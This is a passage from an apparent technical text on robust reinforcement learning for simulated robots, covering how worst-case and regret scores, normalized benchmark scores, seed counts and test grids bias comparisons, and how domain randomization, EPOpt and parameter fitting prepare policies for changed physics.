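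A policy can score well on the drop from nominal return by being consistent, even if it is consistently poor. A policy that earned 300 at every friction would have a drop of zero and beat both A and B. The percentage drop is also hard to interpret when returns are negative. Tanabe and colleagues trained simulated ants with TD3, the standard algorithm on which M2TD3 builds. The ants earned 3,020 at nominal parameters and −99 at the worst point of a three-parameter grid, a drop of 103%.

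### Regret and its reference policies

Regret measures how far a policy falls short of what is possible at each setting:

regret(π, ξ) = J*(ξ) − J(π, ξ)

An impossible setting adds little regret, because J*, the best achievable return, is low there too. According to Tanabe and colleagues, methods that minimize the largest regret are meant to avoid the overly conservative behaviour that worst-case training often produces.

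J* is usually unknown, so researchers have to estimate it from specialists, and the ranking then depends partly on how well those specialists were trained. In the example, A's largest regret is 1,100, at friction 0.2, and B's is 1,200, at frictions 1.0 and 1.4, so A ranks higher. If the specialist at friction 0.2 had trained better and earned 1,800 instead of 1,600, A's largest regret would be 1,300 and B would rank higher.

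Averaging regret over the grid adds nothing to a comparison of mean returns. A's mean regret is 580 and B's is 880, and this gap of 300 equals the gap between their mean returns. The two gaps are always equal because both policies' regret is measured against the same specialists.

Training specialists also takes a lot of compute. At five million steps each, training one for every point of a 1,000-point grid takes five billion steps per seed. Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026) avoid this by using artificial control tasks whose optimal policies are known, so they can calculate regret exactly at each step. This method doesn't carry over to ordinary MuJoCo bodies, because their optimal policies are unknown.

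### Averaging before or after taking the minimum

Researchers who train with several seeds can calculate a worst-case return in two ways, which can give very different results. Suppose one seed produces a policy that earns 500 on slippery floors and 3,000 on rough ones, and a second seed produces a policy with these returns reversed. If researchers first average over seeds, the result is 1,750 on both floors, so the worst-case return is 1,750. If they first find each policy's minimum and then average the minima, the worst-case return is 500.

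The second figure is more relevant to someone who will deploy one policy. To calculate it, Tanabe and colleagues trained ten policies per method, ran each for 30 episodes at every test point, found each policy's lowest average return, and averaged the ten results. The first figure can never be lower than the second, so worst-case returns are not comparable between papers that calculate them differently.

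### The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) set out to standardize these choices in *RRLS*. Their Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite has six MuJoCo tasks: ant, half cheetah, hopper, walker, inverted pendulum, and a humanoid that has to stand up from the floor. Most tasks come with uncertainty sets of one, two and three parameters, taken largely from Tanabe and colleagues, but the pendulum has no three-parameter set. The table lists the three-parameter sets, with nominal values in brackets.

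| Body | First parameter | Second parameter | Third parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | torso mass 0.1–3 (0.33) | front left leg mass 0.01–3 (0.04) | front right leg mass 0.01–3 (0.06) |
| Half cheetah | friction 0.1–4 (0.4) | torso mass 0.1–7 (6.36) | back thigh mass 0.1–3 (1.53) |
| Hopper | friction 0.1–3 (1.0) | torso mass 0.1–3 (3.53) | thigh mass 0.1–4 (3.93) |
| Humanoid | torso mass 0.1–16 (8.32) | right foot mass 0.1–5 (1.77) | left thigh mass 0.1–8 (4.53) |
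| Walker | friction 0.1–4 (0.7) | torso mass 0.1–5 (3.53) | thigh mass 0.1–6 (3.93) |

Every hopper on the test grid has a torso lighter than the nominal mass, so these tests don't measure how well a policy handles heavier loads.

The test points form a uniform mesh over the set. According to the code page of SuReLI, the group that hosts the software, the default is ten divisions per parameter, as in the 1,000-point grid described earlier. Training again lasted five million steps, and Zouitine and colleagues used ten seeds per method, with five episodes per seed at each point. They then rescaled each return v:

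score = (v − v_TD3) / |v_M2TD3 − v_TD3|

These scores use the same scale as the earlier drift results. TD3, trained at nominal parameters, always scores 0, and M2TD3 scores 1 by construction wherever it beats TD3, as it did on all five tasks in this comparison. The table shows the scores of domain randomization and RARL, the adversarial method that Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017.

| Task | Randomization, worst case | RARL, worst case | Randomization, mean | RARL, mean |
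|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.06 | 0.44 | 1.65 | 0.69 |
| Half cheetah | 1.07 | 0.13 | 2.31 | −1.30 |
| Hopper | 0.86 | 0.50 | 2.08 | −0.99 |
| Humanoid | 0.04 | 0.44 | 1.15 | 0.47 |
| Walker | 0.57 | 0.12 | 1.22 | −0.35 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.33 | 1.68 | −0.30 |

Domain randomization did best on the mean, and M2TD3 did best in the worst case on every task except the half cheetah. RARL beat domain randomization in the worst case only on the ant and the humanoid. (The paper's discussion names the other three tasks as RARL's wins, but its own table shows the reverse.)

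A policy can do better than TD3 in the worst case and still do worse on average. On the hopper, RARL's worst-case return was 170, against 69 for TD3, but its mean return was 276, against 733 for TD3.

M2TD3's lead over domain randomization in the worst case, 1.0 against 0.52, has strong statistical support only on the ant, one of five tasks. There, M2TD3's return was 2,323 and domain randomization's was 20, a gap of nearly ten standard errors. On the walker, the returns were 2,214 and 1,318, but they varied so much between seeds that a 95% interval for the difference includes zero. On the other three tasks, the difference is smaller than its standard error. Domain randomization's lead on the mean has stronger support, with gaps of more than four standard errors on the ant, half cheetah and hopper.

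### Problems with the normalized score

The score divides by the gap between M2TD3 and TD3, so a small gap inflates both the differences between methods and the noise between seeds. On the humanoid, the two methods' worst-case returns differ by about 7,300, while M2TD3's return has a standard deviation between seeds of about 24,300. That standard deviation is 3.3 on the normalized scale, where TD3 and M2TD3 are 1 apart. A humanoid score of 0.44 or 0.04 is therefore mostly noise, but it counts as much as the ant score in the average over tasks.

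A small gap can also make a modest improvement produce a high score. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) applies the same formula to IWOCS, a method that trains on a growing list of difficult settings. IWOCS scored 7.75 on the three-parameter humanoid, where its mean return was 61% above TD3's, but only 1.14 on the two-parameter walker, where its mean return was 85% above TD3's.

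M2TD3 itself scores −1 where it does worse than TD3, because the formula takes the absolute value of the gap between them. This happened on the three-parameter hopper, where M2TD3's mean return was 850 and TD3's was 1,150. In such cases, a score of 1 does not mean "as good as M2TD3".

Rescaling also makes mistakes harder to notice. The IWOCS paper takes its M2TD3 and TD3 returns from Tanabe and colleagues, who printed them in different powers of ten. On the two-parameter hopper, the worst-case returns are 210 for TD3, 533 for M2TD3 and 3,268 for IWOCS, which gives IWOCS a score of about 9.5. The published score is 6.34, which is correct only if TD3's return is 21. On the two-parameter humanoid, M2TD3's worst-case score should be −1 instead of the published 1, because its return was 65,000 and TD3's was 73,000. Correcting the units raises IWOCS's average over all tasks only from 1.88 to about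 2.1, but it changes several individual task scores substantially.

Even the reference returns vary between papers. On the three-parameter ant, M2TD3 had a worst-case return of about 100 in Tanabe and colleagues' tests and 2,323 in RRLS. Both papers used the same parameter ranges and five million training steps, and the RRLS researchers ran the original M2TD3 code. Neither paper explains the difference. Normalized scores from the two papers are therefore on different scales, which readers can see only from the raw returns.

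### Which settings the mean counts

A mean over a uniform mesh treats every part of the range as equally important, which is a strong assumption when the nominal value lies near one end. The half cheetah's nominal friction is 0.4, in a range from 0.1 to 4.0. Of ten equally spaced points, only the one at 0.1 lies below the nominal value, and five lie above 2.0, which is five times the nominal value. The mean therefore mainly measures how the cheetah runs on very high-friction floors, and a policy that fails on slippery floors loses little of its score.

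If the points were spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 38% of the range would lie below the nominal value, instead of 8%. Neither spacing is correct in general. An engineer who knows how often a robot will operate on each surface should weight the test points by those frequencies.

In the two-policy example, suppose friction 0.2 occurs with probability w and the other four frictions share the rest equally. The expected returns are

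A: 500·w + 2,750·(1 − w)

B: 1,500·w + 2,125·(1 − w)

The two policies have equal means when slippery floors make up about 38% of cases (w ≈ 0.38). Above that share, B has the higher mean, even though neither policy has changed.

The score also depends on the limits of the tested range. Tanabe and colleagues tested half-cheetah policies, trained with TD3 at nominal friction, on two friction ranges. From 0.1 to 3.0, the mean return was 3,730 and the worst-case return was 30. With the upper limit raised to 4.0, the mean fell to 2,790 and the worst case to −340. RRLS uses an upper limit of 3.0 in its one-parameter set and 4.0 in its larger sets, so part of any difference in returns between the one-parameter set and the larger ones comes from the wider friction range.

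### Why the measured minimum is too low

The worst-case return is the lowest of many noisy averages, so it tends to come from a test point with unlucky episodes and to understate the policy's quality. Choosing the best of several checkpoints overstates it for the same reason. If a policy is equally good at every test point and the errors are independent and roughly normal, the size of the bias in the worst-case return depends only on the number of points and the standard error of each average.

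The table is based on an assumed standard deviation of 300 in returns between episodes. Its last two columns use the numbers of episodes per test point in RRLS and in the tests by Tanabe and colleagues.

| Test points | Bias in standard errors | Bias with 5 episodes | Bias with 30 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 206 | 84 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 336 | 137 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 435 | 178 |

Adding a parameter to the grid therefore lowers the measured worst case even if the policy handles that parameter perfectly.

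The bias is largest for policies that perform evenly, which are the ones that should score well on a robustness test. Suppose one policy has an average return of 2,000 at all 1,000 points, and another averages 3,000 at 999 points and 1,700 at the last. With five episodes per point, the first policy's measured minimum will be about 1,565. The second's will be about 1,700, because no other point has a return low enough to be mistaken for the worst, so the second policy will rank higher even though its true minimum is lower.

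More episodes per point reduce this bias, but more seeds do not remove it, since each policy's minimum is too low in the same way. It takes fewer episodes to use the first batch only to find the worst point and then run new episodes there. For a 1,000-point grid with five episodes per point, 100 extra episodes increase the total by only 2%. The average of the new episodes is an unbiased estimate of the return at that point, although the true worst point may be elsewhere.

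CVaR is less sensitive than the minimum to noise in the estimated returns. If a policy performs equally well at 1,000 grid points, the average of the lowest 10% of estimates is about 1.75 standard errors below the true return, compared with 3.2 for the minimum.

### What a coarse mesh misses

A grid can also make the worst case look too good, because the policy may fail between test points. Ten equally spaced frictions from 0.1 to 4.0 are 0.43 apart, so a policy could fail at every friction from 0.54 to 0.93, 10% of the range, without the test detecting it. Varying two more parameters, with ten values each, brings the grid to 1,000 points but does not narrow these gaps, because every point still uses one of the same ten frictions.

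The gaps in the mesh are most serious near small nominal values. The ant's front left leg has a nominal mass of 0.04, and the two lowest test masses are 0.01 and 0.34. The second is more than eight times the nominal mass, so the leg is never tested at two or three times its nominal mass.

If 1,000 points were chosen at random, some would almost certainly land in the friction band, since each has a 10% chance of doing so. Abdullah and colleagues used 1,000 random hoppers in this way. Random points are less reliable for finding small regions. If a region covers 0.1% of the set, there is a 37% chance that all 1,000 points miss it.

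### How many seeds are enough

Most papers use few seeds because training takes a lot of computation. Agarwal and colleagues found that 3 to 10 runs per task were typical. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small samples from these runs to see how much published results could vary by chance. Median scores became reliable only with about 50 to 100 runs, well above the 20 or 30 many researchers considered enough. The algorithms played from screen images, so the exact numbers may not carry over to robots.

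If the scores of n seeds have a standard deviation s, a simple 95% interval for their mean is

mean ± t · s / √n

where t is a constant from Student's t-distribution that grows as n gets smaller. The interval extends 9.0 standard deviations to each side with two seeds, 2.5 with three, 1.24 with five, 0.72 with ten and 0.47 with twenty. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a set of MuJoCo-based safety tasks, observed a similar pattern. Their intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, so they settled on ten.

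This formula works best when scores follow a normal distribution, and they often don't. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO and SAC, another standard algorithm, with 100 seeds each on 59 control tasks. In about two thirds of the cases, the results differed significantly from a normal distribution, and some had two peaks. On a pendulum swing-up task, about 30% of PPO runs failed, and their scores fell outside a band of one standard deviation around the mean.

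If 30% of runs fail, there is a 34% chance that none of three seeds fails, and a 17% chance that none of five does. Tanaka and Mahmood therefore recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of runs, divided by the range of possible returns. However, with only ten seeds, these percentiles depend almost entirely on the best and worst runs. The study also measured average return during training at fixed parameters, so it does not show how much the robustness of finished policies varies.

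A bootstrap interval does not assume a normal distribution. The researcher draws n seeds at random from the n available, with repeats allowed, recalculates the score, and does this thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting scores. For a robustness grid, the researcher should keep all of a seed's test points together when resampling, because they come from the same policy. Treating 1,000 test points as 1,000 independent results would make the interval far too narrow.

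*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text on the field, recommends bootstrap intervals for skewed scores. But these intervals cannot make up for too few runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that their bootstrap intervals were too narrow with three runs.

Success rates need a different interval, because the usual formula gives a width of zero when every run succeeds. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses the Wilson interval, which does not. When all 50 of its seeds succeed, the 95% interval for the success rate of new seeds runs from 92.9% to 100%. The lower limit is n / (n + 3.84) when all n seeds succeed, so it falls to 72% for ten seeds and 57% for five. As with mean returns, running more test episodes per seed does not make up for having few seeds.

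Papers that compare many methods also have to allow for chance findings. RRLS compares four methods with TD3 on five tasks, using two scores, which makes 40 comparisons. Even if none of the methods differed from TD3, testing each comparison at the 5% level would produce about two "significant" differences on average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests stricter thresholds in such cases. The simplest way to set one is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons and gives 0.125% here.

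## Training on randomly drawn parameters

Domain randomization, in which the simulator draws new values of the physical parameters ξ for each training episode, is the most direct way to prepare a policy for changes in those parameters. The idea is older than deep learning. Researchers were already adding random noise to simulated sensors and motors in 1995, according to Muratore, Ramos and colleagues in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*. Later methods vary the simulator's parameters directly.

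### The objective and the training loop

Ordinary training maximizes J(π, ξ₀), the expected return at the nominal parameters. Domain randomization maximizes the average over a fixed distribution p:

J_DR(π) = E_{ξ∼p} [ J(π, ξ) ]

The return in this objective is usually discounted. Test results in this section are undiscounted.

Training repeats the following steps.

1. Draw ξ from p, for example each parameter uniformly from its own interval.
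2. Write the values into the simulator and reset the body.
3. Run the current policy for one episode with ξ fixed, and record the states, actions and rewards.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until there are enough episodes for an update.
5. Change the policy's weights to raise the average return, using an ordinary algorithm such as PPO.

Muratore and colleagues note that the usual practice of drawing parameters once per episode has no rigorous justification, but that drawing them at every step would make returns much noisier.

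Drawing new parameter values throughout training also helps. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (Nguyen-Le and Matni, 2026) found that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, drawing new systems at every update gave better and more consistent controllers than using one fixed sample.

### One compromise for all parameters

A policy without memory has to use one rule for every ξ, so for the block on the rail it trades speed at low mass for safety at high mass. The training range determines where this compromise falls. Suppose the pull stays at k = 100 N/m, the block starts at rest 1 m from its target, and training chooses only the braking weight d. If the cost is the squared displacement added up over time, it works out as

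cost = m / (2d) + d / (2k)

The best braking for a known mass m is d = √(k·m). When the mass is drawn at random, the best braking is d = √(k·m̄), where m̄ is the average mass. The table compares the resulting controllers with the best controller for each mass.

| Training masses | Braking d | Extra cost at 1 kg | Extra cost at 9 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg only | 10 | 0% | 67% |
| 1–9 kg | 22.4 | 34% | 4% |
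| 1–25 kg | 36.1 | 94% | 2% |

In this example, training on a 5 kg block alone would have given the same controller as training on 1 to 9 kg, because the cost rises linearly with mass.

Randomization achieves more when some parameter values cause outright failure. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, give the example of a system whose state grows by a factor of 1.05 per step without control. If an engineer estimates the factor at 1.01, the optimal controller for that estimate lowers the factor by only 0.0424. The true state then still grows by a factor of 1.0076 per step, and the long-run cost is infinite. If the training range extended beyond 1.05, this controller's average cost would be infinite, so training would have to produce a stronger controller.

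### EPOpt: updating on the worst episodes

A high average can hide failures at a few parameter settings. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, therefore maximized CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction ε of cases:

maximize E [ J(π, ξ) | J(π, ξ) ≤ q_ε ]

where q_ε is the return that a fraction ε of the parameter draws fall below. In each round, EPOpt draws 240 sets of parameters and runs one episode with each. It ranks the episodes by discounted return, discards all but the worst fraction ε, and updates the policy on the rest. At ε = 0.1, this leaves 24 episodes. At ε = 1, EPOpt is ordinary domain randomization.

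For the block with masses from 1 to 9 kg, the worst tenth of episodes are those in which the block weighs more than 8.2 kg. EPOpt at ε = 0.1 would therefore raise the braking from 22.4 to 29.3. The extra cost would almost vanish at 9 kg but rise from 34% to 64% at 1 kg.

The formula ranks parameter settings by their average return. The algorithm differs slightly in that it uses only one episode per setting, so some of the 24 episodes may be poor because of an unlucky start rather than difficult parameters.

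Rajeswaran and colleagues first varied only the hopper's torso mass. They trained three policies with TRPO, each at a single mass (3, 6 or 9), and an EPOpt policy on masses drawn from a normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5. With the single-mass policies, the hopper fell even when its torso mass differed only slightly from the training mass. The EPOpt policy did well at nearly every mass tested, with almost no loss compared with the single-mass policies.

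This comparison does not show whether the variation or the focus on bad episodes made the difference, but a second experiment does. Rajeswaran and colleagues varied four parameters of the hopper: torso mass from 3 to 9, ground friction from 1.5 to 2.5, joint damping from 1 to 4, and armature (extra inertia at the joints) from 0.5 to 1.5. They then tested policies on a grid of parameter values.

| Training | Mean return | Standard deviation | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
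|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average parameters only | 1,710 | 1,140 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |
| Randomized, ε = 1 | 3,224 | 1,060 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| ε = 0.5 | 3,122 | 1,009 | 984 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| ε = 0.2 | 3,097 | 665 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
| ε = 0.1 | 3,063 | 579 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| ε = 0.05 | 2,889 | 502 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Plain randomization accounts for the whole 89% gain in the mean. Lowering ε to 0.1 reduces that mean by 5% but more than doubles the 10th percentile. At ε = 0.5, however, both low percentiles are worse than under plain randomization, though this may be variation between training runs.

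Another test fixed the torso mass at 6 during training and varied only the other three parameters. The EPOpt policy still worked across a broad range of torso masses, but a narrower one than when training also varied the mass.

A small ε also makes learning harder. Rajeswaran and colleagues found training unstable when they discarded the good episodes from the start, probably because the policy then explored too little to find good behaviour. They trained with ε = 1 for the first 100 rounds before lowering it. Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report a similar problem with other robust methods, which explored too little to discover how to swing up a pendulum. EPOpt also depends heavily on the base algorithm, as it failed almost completely with A2C in Packer and colleagues' benchmark.

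### When the range is too narrow or too wide

A policy trained without randomization can perform well in simulation at nominal parameters and still fail on the real robot. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), such a policy survived about as often in simulation as policies trained with randomization. On the real bicycle, policies of this kind caused strong vibrations and an immediate fall. These policies were also trained without simulated noise, so the lack of parameter variation may be only part of the reason.

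Training on even a modest range of parameters can help a great deal. *GzDRL* (2026) trained a simulated quadrotor to balance a pole, varying mass, inertia and motor response times by up to 10%. The resulting policy earned 7% less reward during training than one trained on fixed parameters (398 against 428), but 46% more in 1,000 test episodes with varied parameters (643 against 440).

Beyond some point, more variation makes the policy worse. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares narrow, intermediate and wide ranges for a humanoid walking at a commanded speed. The typical error in forward speed was 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.20 m/s with intermediate ones and 0.27 m/s with wide ones. Sideways speed and turning hardly changed. The wide ranges made the policy more cautious, much as wide ranges slowed the 1 kg block.

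Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) report the broadest recent measurement in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*. They trained PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 (which plans with a learned model) on 18 simulated tasks, using either nominal parameters or one of four widths of randomization. The table shows three of these widths and the harder of two test sets, as multiples of the nominal values.

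| Parameter | Narrow | Broad | Extensive | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.85–1.15 | 0.70–1.30 | 0.50–1.80 | 0.70–0.85 or 1.15–1.30 |
| Damping | 0.70–1.50 | 0.50–2.00 | 0.30–3.00 | 0.50–0.70 or 1.50–2.00 |
| Motor strength | 0.85–1.15 | 0.70–1.30 | 0.50–1.60 | 0.70–0.85 or 1.15–1.30 |
| Friction | 0.70–1.30 | 0.50–1.50 | 0.30–2.00 | 0.50–0.70 or 1.30–1.50 |
| Link length | 0.95–1.05 | 0.85–1.15 | 0.80–1.20 | 0.85–0.95 or 1.05–1.15 |

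Policies trained on a narrow range of parameters often outperformed those trained only on the nominal values when tested near those values, but widening the range further could remove the gain. On the shifted test, policies trained on the broad and extensive ranges did not consistently outperform those trained on narrower ranges, even though only the broad and extensive ranges fully covered the test parameters. In the task of spinning an object with a simulated finger, policies trained on a narrow range did well on parameters outside it. No algorithm was consistently better than the others.

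The wider the ranges, the fewer training episodes fall near any given set of parameter values. If the simulator draws all five parameters independently from the extensive ranges, only about one episode in 600 has all five inside the narrow ranges. The other episodes use bodies further from the nominal one, and some of these need quite different behaviour.

Hamed and colleagues tested only the best training run for each setting, on 15 parameter sets per test, so some differences between widths may reflect a lucky run. The study is good evidence that covering the test range doesn't guarantee better transfer, but weak evidence about the best width for any one task.

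### Setting the range by hand or by sensitivity analysis

Most researchers choose the ranges by hand, from experience and rough knowledge of the robot. *CrossBFM* (2026), for example, trains a humanoid while adding or removing up to 3 kg at the pelvis, setting foot friction between 0.3 and 1.2, scaling motor strength by 0.8 to 1.2, and delaying the motors by up to four simulation steps.

Randomly drawn parameters must stay within the limits of both the simulator and the robot. Muratore and colleagues suggest drawing the logarithm of a mass, which ensures that the mass is positive. Values that are plausible individually can still describe an implausible robot when combined. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), training on such combinations can teach the policy the wrong behaviour.

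Sensitivity analysis can narrow down which parameters to vary. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies*, used it for a real cart that has to swing a pole upright. They simulated the cart and pole without a controller and calculated how strongly each parameter affected the motion. Muratore and colleagues recommend starting with the parameters that matter most. Xu and Tran instead chose three motor parameters with low to moderate influence, because their model was already accurate and they wanted to stay close to it.

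They varied these three parameters by up to 5%, and the resulting policy was the only one that worked on the real cart. Policies trained without randomization failed there, as did those trained with more randomized parameters and ranges of 10%. Xu and Tran describe this as limited evidence. The successful policy was also trained with a range that grew over time, so its small final range may not be the only reason it worked.

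In the same study, a higher average reward did not mean a higher success rate. In simulation without added noise, a policy trained at nominal parameters swung the pole up in all 100 test episodes, with an average reward of −1,341. A policy trained from the start with 10% variation in four parameters never succeeded, but had a better average reward of −915. Choosing the range of variation by average reward would therefore have selected the policy that never succeeded. That policy may have scored better because every step in this task gives a negative reward, so an episode loses less if it ends early, for example because the cart runs off its track.

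### Fitting the range to the real system

Measurements from the robot can replace some of the guesswork in choosing the parameter distribution. Rajeswaran and colleagues started their method, EPOpt, with a distribution of torso mass and friction far from the test hopper's values. After each episode on that hopper, they gave more probability to parameters that fit its motion well and retrained the policy on the new distribution. The return passed 2,500, roughly enough to hop through a full episode without falling, after five test episodes. TRPO starting from random weights would have needed more than 20,000 episodes to do as well as EPOpt did after 11.

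*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes two later methods that also alternate between simulation and the robot. SimOpt adjusts the parameter distribution until simulated motion matches recorded motion, and needs no reward measurements from the robot. BayRn tries different distributions and keeps those whose policies get higher reward on the real robot, so it directly measures real-world performance but has to run unproven policies on hardware.

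*DROPO* (2022) avoids those runs by using data collected in advance, for instance while a person guides the robot. It searches for the parameter distribution under which the recorded motion is most probable. None of these methods is strictly zero-shot, because they all use data from the target system.

Fitting parameters cannot correct a simulator that leaves out something important. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* cites a 2018 four-legged robot for which randomized dynamics alone were not enough. The researchers first had to improve their motor model, and then randomized only what remained uncertain.

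### When randomization provably transfers

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, studied how much worse a policy trained with domain randomization can perform than the best policy for the real system. They model training as a latent Markov decision process, in which each episode uses one of M simulators, chosen at random, and the policy does not know which. Each episode has H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 per step, so the gap in undiscounted total reward can be at most H.

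The main result needs three assumptions.

- One of the M simulators matches the real system exactly.
- Training finds the policy with the highest possible average return, and this policy can use its whole history of states and actions.
- From any state, some policy can reach any other state within D steps on average.

The proof starts from a simpler policy that explores until it has identified the simulator well enough to act nearly optimally. Suppose this policy's gap is at most C in every simulator. The randomized policy has the highest average return, so its average gap is also at most C, and its M gaps add up to at most M·C. No gap can be negative, so the gap in the real system cannot exceed this total.

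With a suitable exploring policy, the bound becomes

gap ≤ constant · D · √(M³ · H · log(M·H))

The average loss per step therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√H in long episodes. If every pair of simulators differs clearly in at least one situation, the gap grows only as a power of log H. Chen and colleagues also proved that no policy can always keep the gap below order √(D·M·H).

This result requires memory, because a policy that cannot identify the simulator may keep losing reward at every step. The theorem therefore has little bearing on the memoryless policies used in most of the experiments above. The third assumption also rules out the standard hopper, whose episode ends when it falls. Without that assumption, the gap can grow in proportion to H.

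The bound is also far too loose to predict a return. With ten simulators, D = 10 and H = 1,000, it comes to about 30,000 even without its constant factor, although the gap can't exceed 1,000.

For a continuous range of parameters, Chen and colleagues require the policy's return to change smoothly near the real system. They then divide the main term of their bound by the probability of drawing a simulator close to that system. Wider ranges lower this probability and so weaken the guarantee. For example, doubling the width of each of five independent uniform ranges divides the probability by 32.

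### How much spread the data justify

Fujinami and colleagues studied linear systems with quadratic costs and controllers without memory. An engineer runs N experiments, estimates the parameters, and randomizes around the estimate. For a single unknown parameter, their bound on the extra cost over the best controller has the form

extra cost ≤ 8h / (f·N) + 2h·v + further terms that shrink at least as fast as 1/N

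Here h measures how much an error in the parameter raises the cost, f is the information one experiment gives about the parameter, and v is the variance of the random draws. The term 2h·v is the cost added by randomization. The bound holds only if there are enough experiments and the distribution is sufficiently narrow.

Setting v to zero gives the lowest bound but no protection against a bad estimate. Fujinami and colleagues instead draw parameters uniformly from a confidence region, a set that contains the true values with high probability. As N grows, this region shrinks and v falls in proportion to 1/N, so randomization does not slow the long-run improvement.

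In simulations of a three-dimensional linear system, run with 500 random seeds, randomization stabilized the system with fewer experiments than a controller that treated the estimated parameters as exact. With more data, randomization approached the best possible performance faster than worst-case control did. Fujinami and colleagues have not proved that randomization has an advantage when data is scarce.

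Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analysed the approach behind DROPO. They fit a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ to N recorded transitions, each consisting of a state s, an action a and the next state s′:

maximize Σᵢ log E_{ξ∼N(μ, Σ)} [ P_ξ(s′ᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ) ]

As the data grow, the mean μ of the parameter distribution provably converges to the true parameters, and its covariance converges to zero. The proof assumes that the simulator can reproduce the real system, that its predictions change continuously with the parameters, and that the parameters lie within known bounds. It also assumes that every candidate distribution gives the recorded transitions a probability density above some fixed minimum. Fickinger and colleagues later relax this last assumption.

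In practice, the hardest assumption to satisfy is that the data determine the parameters. If a robot has never slipped, its data show that the floor has enough friction for its gait, but not how much more it has. In such cases, the fit converges only to the set of distributions that explain the data equally well.

A distribution with zero spread is right for a robot whose physical parameters never change. But if engineers fit the distribution to data from an unloaded robot that later picks up a 5 kg load, the data won't reflect that load, and more data of the same kind will only narrow the distribution around the unloaded mass. Engineers still have to decide how much extra variation to add to prepare the policy for such changes.

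## Policies that infer the parameters while they act

A memoryless policy trained on randomized physical parameters learns one compromise behaviour for all of them. If the policy also receives its recent observations and actions, it can estimate the parameters and adjust its behaviour to them.

This is still zero-shot transfer, because the weights stay fixed. Returns in this section are undiscounted.

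### Why hidden parameters call for memory

When the physical parameters are known, the best action depends only on the current state. But two blocks with the same position and velocity can need different forces if their masses differ. A randomized simulator that hides the parameters is therefore a partially observable decision process, in which the agent observes only part of what determines the next state. Chen and colleagues note that the best policy in such a process generally depends on the history of observations and actions.

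Robots with unknown mass or friction are a fairly simple case. *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (2025) points out that the positions and velocities may be fully observable, so that all the uncertainty comes from the hidden parameters. An ideal agent would keep a belief b, a probability distribution over ξ, and update it after every step by Bayes' rule:

b_new(ξ) ∝ b(ξ) · P_ξ(s′ | s, a)

Parameter values that predicted the observed next state s′ well become more probable. *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) describes the ideal policy as one that acts on both the state and the resulting probability distribution over parameters, called the belief. The exact calculation is rarely practical for a robot, so the methods below train neural networks to do something similar.

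### What one push reveals, and what two reveal

Suppose a robot pushes a resting box with a known horizontal force F, strong enough to move it. If m is the mass and μ the friction coefficient, then

F = m·a + μ·m·g

One measured acceleration a gives one equation with two unknowns, so the measurement fits many different boxes. The table shows two of them, with accelerations in m/s².

| Box | Pushed with 10 N | Pushed with 20 N |
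|---|---|---|
| 2 kg, μ = 0.30 | 2.1 | 7.1 |
| 1 kg, μ = 0.81 | 2.1 | 12.1 |

A second push with a different force separates them. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the friction term:

m = (F₂ − F₁) / (a₂ − a₁)

For the heavier box, this gives a mass of 10/5 = 2 kg, and the first equation then gives μ = 0.30. Letting go of the box while it slides can also provide the second measurement, because the box then decelerates at μ·g.

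The two forces should differ clearly so that the mass can be estimated accurately. With pushes of 10 and 11 N, the heavier box's accelerations differ by only 0.5 m/s². If each measured acceleration may be off by 0.1 m/s², the estimated mass can be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.3 kg. With pushes of 10 and 20 N, it is between 1.9 and 2.1 kg. A push below 5.9 N would not move this box and would give only a lower limit on μ·m. How much a policy can learn about the parameters therefore depends on its actions.

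### Explicit identification

In *Preparing for the Unknown*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2017) use two networks. A universal policy π(s, ξ) takes the state s and the physical parameters ξ and outputs an action. An identification network φ estimates ξ from a history of three time steps, the shortest that can reveal an acceleration. At every step, φ estimates ξ again and π uses the new estimate to choose an action.

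Because the simulator provides the true parameters ξ during training, the policy can learn by ordinary reinforcement learning, and the identification network φ can learn by minimizing the squared error ‖φ(history) − ξ‖².

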